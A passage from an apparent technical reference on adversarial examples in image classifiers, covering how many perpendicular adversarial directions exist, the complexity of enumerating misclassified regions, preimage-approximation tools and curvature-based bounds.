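| Perpendicular directions, greedy search | ResNet-50 and WideResNet, CIFAR-10 | None beyond valid pixels | At least 50 | Where the researchers stopped |
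| Perpendicular directions, greedy search | MNIST networks | None beyond valid pixels | Under 30 for over 95% of images | Pixels close to black or white |
| GAAS directions, no longer perpendicular after clipping | Fully connected, MNIST | ℓ2 length of 5 | 44 on the source, 25 also on the target | Ratio of budget to boundary distance |
| GAAS directions, no longer perpendicular after clipping | Convolutional, MNIST | ℓ2 length of 5 | 15 on the source, 2 also on the target | Ratio of budget to boundary distance |
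| Random dimensions an attacker needs | LeNet, CIFAR-10 | About 11 times the boundary distance | About 31 of 3,072 | Length of the gradient's part in the subspace |
| Random dimensions below which success drops markedly | ResNet-50, ImageNet | Range of ℓ∞ budgets | About 15,000 of 150,528 | Norm and budget |
| Chosen dimensions carrying two thirds of the adversarial effect | MNIST network | Small ℓ2 perturbations | 7 of 784 | How unevenly the network amplifies changes |
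| Effective dimension of a class region | WideResNet, CIFAR-10 | None | About 3,060 of 3,072 | Spread of images across the region |

Most of the apparent conflicts come from differences in budgets and definitions. The 7 and the 50 come from different images and networks, but both could be true of the same input, because a few directions can account for most of an attack's strength while dozens of others still reach the boundary at a somewhat greater distance. The 31 random dimensions on CIFAR-10 and the 15,000 on ImageNet come from different norms as well as different image sizes. Restricting the attacker to 1% of the dimensions multiplies the required budget by 10 under ℓ2 and by 100 under ℓ∞.

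The GAAS figures are harder to compare with the greedy ones, even on MNIST. GAAS uses a single gradient and can find many directions even when the boundary is completely flat, whereas the greedy search has to find additional boundaries or curvature. A larger budget would raise the GAAS count but not the greedy count, because the greedy search has no length limit. The class-region estimate uses neither a starting photograph nor a budget, so it could be close to the full input dimension whatever the other numbers in the table are.

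## Can the size of an adversarial subspace be enumerated or bounded?

The 50 directions that Paiton and colleagues found around each CIFAR-10 image are only a lower limit, because they stopped the search early to limit computation. In principle, a ReLU network allows an exact answer, because it consists of finitely many linear pieces and a program could list every piece on which the label is wrong. For image classifiers this list is far too long, so researchers use thin slices of the input space, bounds or random samples instead.

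### Listing the misclassified regions

A ReLU network is linear over all inputs that activate exactly the same neurons, where a neuron is active if its input is positive. These inputs satisfy one linear inequality per neuron, so they form a polytope, a region with flat sides. With two classes, one more inequality defines the part of the polytope that the network mislabels. Under an ℓ∞ budget, the allowed inputs form a cube, so the adversarial set is a finite union of polytopes. Under an ℓ2 budget, they form a ball, so the pieces that reach its surface have a curved side.

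A network with two inputs and two hidden neurons is small enough to work through by hand. Let the correct class's score minus the other class's score be

F(x) = 4 − 2 max(0, x₁) − max(0, x₂).

At the input (1, 1), F is 1, so the label is correct. An ℓ∞ budget of 2 allows every point in the square from −1 to 3 on both axes, which has an area of 16.

| Active neurons | Part of the square | F there | Misclassified part | Area |
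|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | x₁ > 0, x₂ > 0 | 4 − 2x₁ − x₂ | 2x₁ + x₂ > 4 | 5.25 |
| First only | x₁ > 0, x₂ ≤ 0 | 4 − 2x₁ | x₁ > 2 | 1 |
| Second only | x₁ ≤ 0, x₂ > 0 | 4 − x₂ | None | 0 |
| Neither | x₁ ≤ 0, x₂ ≤ 0 | 4 | None | 0 |

The adversarial set is two polygons that together fill 6.25/16, or 39%, of the square. The nearest boundary point is (1.4, 1.2), at an ℓ2 distance of 0.45. *Efficient Preimage Approximation for Neural Network Certification* (Björklund, Zaitsev and colleagues, 2025) treated a tiny but real model in the same way. The network had two hidden neurons and predicted high incomes from three variables. Splitting the inputs by whether each neuron was active left only exact linear pieces, and the lower and upper bounds on the share of people with a positive prediction were equal.

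Even a complete list of polytopes doesn't immediately give the orthogonal count k. To find it, a program would have to choose k polytopes, possibly with repeats, and place one perturbation in each so that the perturbations are mutually perpendicular. Each polytope is easy to search separately, but the condition rᵢ·rⱼ = 0 multiplies unknowns together, so the combined problem is no longer linear.

### Why the list grows too long

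A network with n ReLU neurons has up to 2ⁿ activation patterns. Geometry rules out many of them when there are few inputs. Each neuron in the first layer switches on or off across a flat surface, and n such surfaces cut a d-dimensional space into at most

C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + … + C(n, d)

regions, where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i neurons from n. For 32 neurons, the limit is 529 regions with two inputs, 242,825 with five and about 108 million with ten. From 32 inputs on, all 2³² patterns are possible, or 4.3 billion. Later layers then cut each of these regions further.

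Actual networks can have far fewer regions than the limit. In *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks*, Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman (2025) give an example with six hidden neurons where only 7 of the 64 patterns occur. They also identify six definitions of a linear region in the literature, and this network has between 3 and 7 regions depending on the definition. Under all six, counting the regions exactly is #P-hard even with one hidden layer. This means it is at least as hard as counting the solutions to any problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly. With two or more hidden layers, no efficient algorithm can even approximate the number to within an exponential factor, under standard assumptions in complexity theory.

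A tester doesn't need to count all the regions, however, and could skip those in which every label is correct. The more relevant problem is verification, which means determining whether any input in a given set produces a forbidden output. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, built an exact solver for this problem and used it on ACAS Xu, a prototype collision-avoidance system for aircraft. It handled networks ten times larger than earlier methods could. They also proved that verification is NP-complete. A proposed violation is easy to check by running the network on it, but an algorithm that always finds violations quickly could be used to solve every other problem in NP quickly too. Few researchers expect such an algorithm to exist.

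Deciding whether k is at least 1 means deciding whether any perturbation within the budget changes the label, which is the verification problem. Computing k exactly is therefore at least as hard as verification.

*The #DNN-Verification Problem* (Marzari, Corsi and colleagues, 2023) proved that counting the violating inputs is #P-complete if inputs take finitely many values, as they do on a computer. The proof reuses the construction of Katz and colleagues, which turns a logic puzzle into a network. Each solution of the puzzle corresponds to exactly one violating input, so counting the violating inputs also counts the solutions.

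These are worst-case results, and the proofs use networks built to encode hard puzzles. A network trained on photographs might be easier to analyse, and measured run times show how much easier.

### What exact and approximate methods can handle

The exact counter that Marzari and colleagues built uses a verifier to check whether a box of inputs contains no violations or only violations. If the box contains a mix, the program halves it and repeats the check on each half. On a network with two inputs and two hidden layers of 32 neurons, this took between 196 and 234 minutes. With five inputs and the same hidden layers, it had not finished after 24 hours. The method is slow partly because boxes fit slanted boundaries badly. The line 2x₁ + x₂ = 4 in the example above would need infinitely many boxes if the program did not stop at a fixed grid.

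Their approximate method, CountingProVe, samples violations, splits the box so that about half of them fall on each side, and keeps one side at random. It repeats this until the remaining box is small enough to count exactly, then scales the count back up. Each run also lowers its estimate by 1.4%, which limits the chance of an overestimate to 98.6%. The chance that all of 350 independent runs overestimate is below 1%, so the lowest result is a lower bound with more than 99% confidence. Running the method on the safe inputs gives the upper bound.

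CountingProVe took about four hours on ACAS Xu networks, which have five inputs and 300 hidden neurons. For one network, it estimated that the share of inputs that violate the property was between 2.35% and 5.22%. Marzari and colleagues state a confidence of at least 99% for such intervals, but either bound can be wrong separately, so the guarantee that both hold is closer to 98.4%.

Other methods describe the region instead of counting its points. They use polytopes to cover the preimage of a chosen output, which is the set of inputs that lead to that output. Marzari, Bicego and colleagues (2025), in *On the Probabilistic Learnability of Compact Neural Network Preimage Bounds*, ran an exact method on small collision-avoidance networks. It produced 131 polytopes on average and took 6,352 seconds. It could not handle the larger networks in their study, which control simulated vehicles and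 a balancing pole.

Marzari and colleagues' own method, RF-ProVe, allows a small error. It trains decision trees on 20,000 random inputs, selects the boxes whose inputs all seem to give the desired output, and tests each box with fresh random samples. On the hardest control task, it covered 90% of the preimage with 136 boxes in 66 seconds. The method's guarantee doesn't extend to images, because the coverage theorem requires enough samples to fill every small cell of the input space. For 784 input dimensions, that means more than 3⁷⁸⁴ samples, or about 10³⁷⁴. They left out MNIST and CIFAR, partly because regions of pixel space are hard to interpret and partly because the competing methods already struggled with the control tasks.

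Björklund and colleagues work with images but let only a small patch vary. Their method, PREMAP2, replaces each undecided ReLU with linear lower and upper bounds, then splits on the neurons whose bounds are loosest until the resulting polytopes cover 90% of the preimage. The images are 32 by 32 pixels and the patches 3 by 3 to 6 by 6, so between 27 and 108 of the 3,072 inputs can take any value. On traffic signs, PREMAP2 reached 90% coverage within ten minutes in 85% of cases for a fully connected network with 900 hidden neurons, and in 70% for a convolutional network whose first layer alone has 28,800 neurons. The previous version did so in 50% of cases for the fully connected network and 36% for the convolutional one.

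| Method | What it produces | Network | Free inputs | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact counter | Exact share of violations | 64 hidden neurons | 2 | 3 to 4 hours |
| Exact counter | Exact share of violations | 64 hidden neurons | 5 | No answer in 24 hours |
| CountingProVe | Interval for the share | 300 hidden neurons | 5 | About 4 hours |
| PREMAP2 | Polytopes covering 90% | Convolutional, over 28,800 neurons | 27 to 108 | 70% of cases in 10 minutes |

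The PREMAP2 experiments approximate the preimage of the correct label, which is the set of patches that leave the label unchanged, so a 90% coverage target reveals little about rare mistakes. Suppose that 99.9% of the possible patches leave the label unchanged. Polytopes covering 90% of those patches are consistent with almost any arrangement of the 0.1% that change it. PREMAP2 can also compute an outer bound, a set that contains the whole preimage and is at most 10% larger. In this example, the set of all patches meets that requirement, so the program stops immediately without finding any mistakes. Björklund and colleagues report that many of their outer bounds were trivial for this reason.

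Computing the preimage of the wrong label instead doesn't solve the problem, because PREMAP2 estimates volumes from about 2,000 random samples, and probably none of them would fall in a small adversarial region. *Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates* (2026) still treats exact preimages as infeasible in general and uses approximations.

### Exact slices through large networks

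Exact geometry can be computed for much larger networks if we look at only two dimensions at a time. *SplineCam* (Humayun, Balestriero and colleagues, 2023) starts with a flat polygon placed anywhere in the input space. Each neuron in the first layer cuts the polygon along a straight line. Inside each resulting piece, the second layer's inputs are linear functions of position, so its neurons also cut along straight lines. The program repeats this through to the last layer, where the decision boundary is the line on which two class scores are equal.

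This is feasible because n lines cut a plane into at most 1 + n + n(n − 1)/2 pieces, however many inputs the network has. For 1,000 neurons in one layer, that is 500,501 pieces instead of up to 2¹⁰⁰⁰. SplineCam found 132,000 regions in 134 seconds for a 1,000-neuron layer with 8,002 inputs. For VGG16, which has 138 million parameters, finding 1,000 regions took about seven minutes. The method works only with piecewise-linear networks, and Humayun and colleagues replaced some of VGG16's pooling layers with simpler ones.

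A slice through an input and two of its adversarial directions shows exactly where the boundary runs between them, so it can't miss a gap that falls between samples. But a plane has only two perpendicular directions, so a single slice can confirm at most k = 2. Checking every pair among 50 known directions would take 1,225 slices, or about six days at seven minutes each, and would still leave out every perturbation that mixes three or more of the directions. *On the Geometry of Deep Learning* (2024) leaves an efficient extension to higher-dimensional slices for future research.

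### Bounding k from the gradient and the curvature

Even if the subspace can't be enumerated, it may be possible to bound k above and below. The bounds below are this reference's own calculation, not a published theorem, and extend the GAAS argument from a flat boundary to a curved one.

For two classes, let F again be the correct class's score minus the other's. At the input, F has value γ > 0 and gradient g. Suppose F's curvature is at most β within a distance ε of the input, which is the smoothness condition from *TRS*. Over a step of length ε from the input, F then differs from its linear approximation by at most βε²/2.

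For the guaranteed number, choose k perpendicular unit vectors u₁, …, uₖ that all have a cosine of 1/√k with −g, the direction in which F falls fastest. A step of length ε along any of them gives

F(x + εuᵢ) ≤ γ − ε‖g‖/√k + βε²/2.

The right-hand side is zero or less, so that the step reaches the boundary, whenever

k ≤ (ε‖g‖ / (γ + βε²/2))².

At least this many perpendicular adversarial directions must exist, after rounding down and capping the number at d.

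For the ceiling, consider any adversarial step of length t, with t no greater than ε, at an angle θ to −g. Curvature can help the attacker by at most βt²/2, so reaching the boundary requires

t‖g‖ cos θ ≥ γ − βt²/2.

The cosine this requires is smallest for the longest step, t = ε. If γ is greater than βε²/2, every adversarial direction therefore has a cosine of at least (γ − βε²/2)/(ε‖g‖) with −g. The squared cosines of perpendicular directions add up to at most 1, so

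k ≤ (ε‖g‖ / (γ − βε²/2))²,

again rounded down and capped at d. If γ is not greater than βε²/2, a direction could be adversarial without leaning toward −g at all, and the argument gives no ceiling below d.

With ε = 1, ‖g‖ = 4 and γ = 1, the two bounds depend on the curvature as follows.

| Curvature β | Guaranteed directions | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16 | 16 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 28 |
| 1 | 7 | 64 |
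| 2 | 4 | d |
| 7 | 0 | d |

At β = 0, the bounds coincide and give the count for a flat boundary. At β = 0.5, k lies between 10 and 28. By β = 7, the bounds have widened to 0 and d, so they no longer restrict the number of adversarial directions.

Real networks probably fall in the uninformative range. ReLU networks have no finite β. In a smooth network, β has to bound the curvature at every point within the budget, in every direction, so one sharply curved direction determines its value even if thousands of others are almost flat. Both correction terms are needed, because Paiton and colleagues found positive and negative curvature at every boundary point they measured. One term would disappear if all of F's curvature had the same sign. Their measurements can't be used to calculate β, because they cover selected points on the boundary and not the whole ball around the input. The bounds should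 be tightest for adversarially trained networks, whose boundaries were flatter.

With more than two classes, the upper bound is even looser. Each adversarial direction leads to at least one wrong class, so the total number of directions can be as large as the sum of the upper bounds for the individual wrong classes. The guaranteed number of directions is at least the largest number guaranteed for any single wrong class.

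### A certified radius does not limit k beyond it

Verification tools can sometimes prove that no perturbation shorter than some radius R changes the label. The number of mutually perpendicular adversarial directions, k, is then zero for any budget below R, but the proof doesn't limit k for larger budgets. For example, suppose two classifiers have the same certified radius R at some input. The first has a flat boundary at distance R, and the second gives the correct label only inside a ball of radius R around the input. At a budget 1% larger than R, k is 1 for the first classifier and equals the input dimension d for the second, which is 784 on MNIST.

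In this respect, a certificate is like a measurement of the boundary distance ρ. If the boundary is flat, the certified radius R implies k ≤ (ε/R)², but the certificate contains no information about the boundary's curvature.

### When a small subspace must contain a perturbation

Some theorems instead prove that adversarial perturbations exist in a subspace the attacker has fixed in advance. *Origins of Low-dimensional Adversarial Perturbations* was motivated by black-box attacks that succeed with surprisingly few dimensions. One of them, SimBA, changes only 1,665 of the about 150,000 coordinates in an ImageNet photograph, chosen at random, and succeeds more than 98.6% of the time.

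The theory applies to a classifier that labels inputs by the sign of a function f, and to an attacker who wants to move inputs from the positive class to the negative one. A subspace V is viable, with parameters α and δ, if the projection of the normalized gradient onto V has length at least α for all but a fraction δ of the inputs. Some alignment between V and the gradient is necessary for a general guarantee, because moving within a subspace perpendicular to the gradient may never reach the boundary.

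The main theorem also assumes that the curvature of f is at most β, and that the gradient is at least G long for all but a share s of the inputs. If ε is at most αG/β, the attacker can fool the classifier on at least a share

P(m ≤ αε/2) − δ − s

of the positive inputs, averaged over the choice of V if V is random. Here m = f/‖∇f‖ is the boundary distance that the gradient predicts, and P is the share of inputs for which the inequality holds.

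The proof resembles the calculation of the guaranteed k. A step of length ε along the gradient's projection onto V lowers f by at least εα‖∇f‖, minus a curvature term of at most βε²/2. The limit on ε keeps that term below half of the linear decrease, so f still falls by at least εα‖∇f‖/2, which explains the 2 in αε/2.

For example, a subspace of 196 random dimensions out of 784 on MNIST is viable with α = 0.4 and δ = 4%. An attacker who controls those dimensions should succeed on at least the share of inputs with m ≤ ε/5, minus 4% and minus s. A perturbation budget of five times the predicted boundary distance is therefore enough for nearly all inputs, as long as the gradients are large and the curvature is low.

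A subspace that follows the gradients can be much smaller. If the gradients at many inputs concentrate in a few directions, V can be the span of those directions. If V contains, on average, 90% of the squared length of the unit gradients, at least 87% of inputs have half or more of their gradient's length in V. This gives a theoretical reason why universal perturbations built from a network's most common gradient directions work. To test for transfer, one could compute V on a source model and measure α and δ for the target, although the paper applies its theorems to one classifier at a time.

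The bound is nearly tight for some classifiers. If f is convex and the part of the gradient's direction in V has length at most α everywhere, the attacker can succeed on at most the share of inputs with m ≤ αε. The lower bound is the share with m ≤ αε/2, so the two bounds determine the necessary budget for these classifiers to within a factor of about two.

The theorems' assumptions limit how far they apply to networks in use. One version replaces the curvature condition with a limit on how much the gradient changes nearby, and covers wide ReLU networks with random hidden weights. Another covers two-layer networks whose weights hardly change during training. The theory does not extend to fully trained networks in general, or to more than two classes. The predicted lower bounds held in experiments on a fully trained network that classified images of digits as 0 or 8. But the predictions treated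 the gradient as constant around each image, so the agreement is more evidence that this network is nearly linear there than a test of the theorem for curved networks.

The 2022 version of *Origins of Low-dimensional Adversarial Perturbations* shows that if a class region is bounded and its inputs are spread evenly throughout it, one random vector can push nearly all of them out. The vector's length need only be of the order of 1/√d of a typical input's, because most of the volume of a high-dimensional region lies close to its surface. In a high-dimensional ball, a random vector 4/√d times as long as the radius moves about 95% of the points outside. For d = 784, the vector's length is a seventh of the radius.

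This doesn't describe natural images. They don't fill a class region evenly, and random noise of that kind is a poor attack on them. If this did describe them, the same random vector would fool every model whose regions are bounded, which would explain transfer.

Like the measurements in random subspaces, these theorems show how few dimensions an attacker needs, not how many perpendicular adversarial directions there are.

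### Many directions, almost no volume

The remaining option is to add random perturbations to an input and record how often the predicted label changes. This takes little compute and works for any network. Tramèr and colleagues describe adversarial examples as filling a negligible fraction of the input space, but also estimate that they span dozens of dimensions. A linear model shows how both can be true.

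If the boundary distance is 0.15 times the perturbation budget, the model has 44 perpendicular adversarial directions in any input space with at least 44 dimensions. A random direction is adversarial only if its cosine with the shortest route to the boundary is at least 0.15. In an input space with d dimensions, that cosine varies around zero with a standard deviation of 1/√d, so 0.15 is 4.2 standard deviations above zero on MNIST and 8.3 on CIFAR-10.

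| Input dimension d | Perpendicular directions | Share of random directions that work | Samples for a 95% chance of finding one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 784 (MNIST) | 44 | About 1 in 80,000 | About 250,000 |
| 3,072 (CIFAR-10) | 44 | About 3 in 10¹⁷ | About 10¹⁷ |
| 150,528 (ImageNet) | 44 | Below 1 in 10⁷⁰⁰ | Above 10⁷⁰⁰ |

Each of the 44 directions points only slightly toward the decision boundary, but a random direction in a high-dimensional space is extremely unlikely to point even that much toward it. Sampling from the whole ball of allowed perturbations instead of its surface would not help, because almost all of the ball's volume is near the surface.

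Clean samples do give a valid statistical bound on the volume. If a share p of all perturbations change the label, the probability that n independent samples all leave it unchanged is (1 − p)ⁿ. When n clean samples have been drawn, any p for which this probability is below 5% can be ruled out, which leaves

p ≤ 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

with 95% confidence. A million clean samples therefore limit the adversarial share to about 3 in a million. On MNIST, that would rule out the linear model above, whose share is about four times as large. On CIFAR-10, the model's share is some hundred billion times smaller than the limit, so a million clean samples are exactly what we should expect to see. At a billion samples per second, finding one of its adversarial perturbations by chance would take about three years.

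RF-ProVe uses the same rule with stricter settings. To show with 99.9% confidence that at least 99.5% of a box has the desired output, it needs

n = ln(0.001)/ln(0.995),

or 1,379 samples without a mistake. That may be a reasonable tolerance for a controller facing random conditions. It offers little protection against an attacker, since an input with 44 perpendicular adversarial directions could sit inside an accepted box and use up almost none of the permitted 0.5%.
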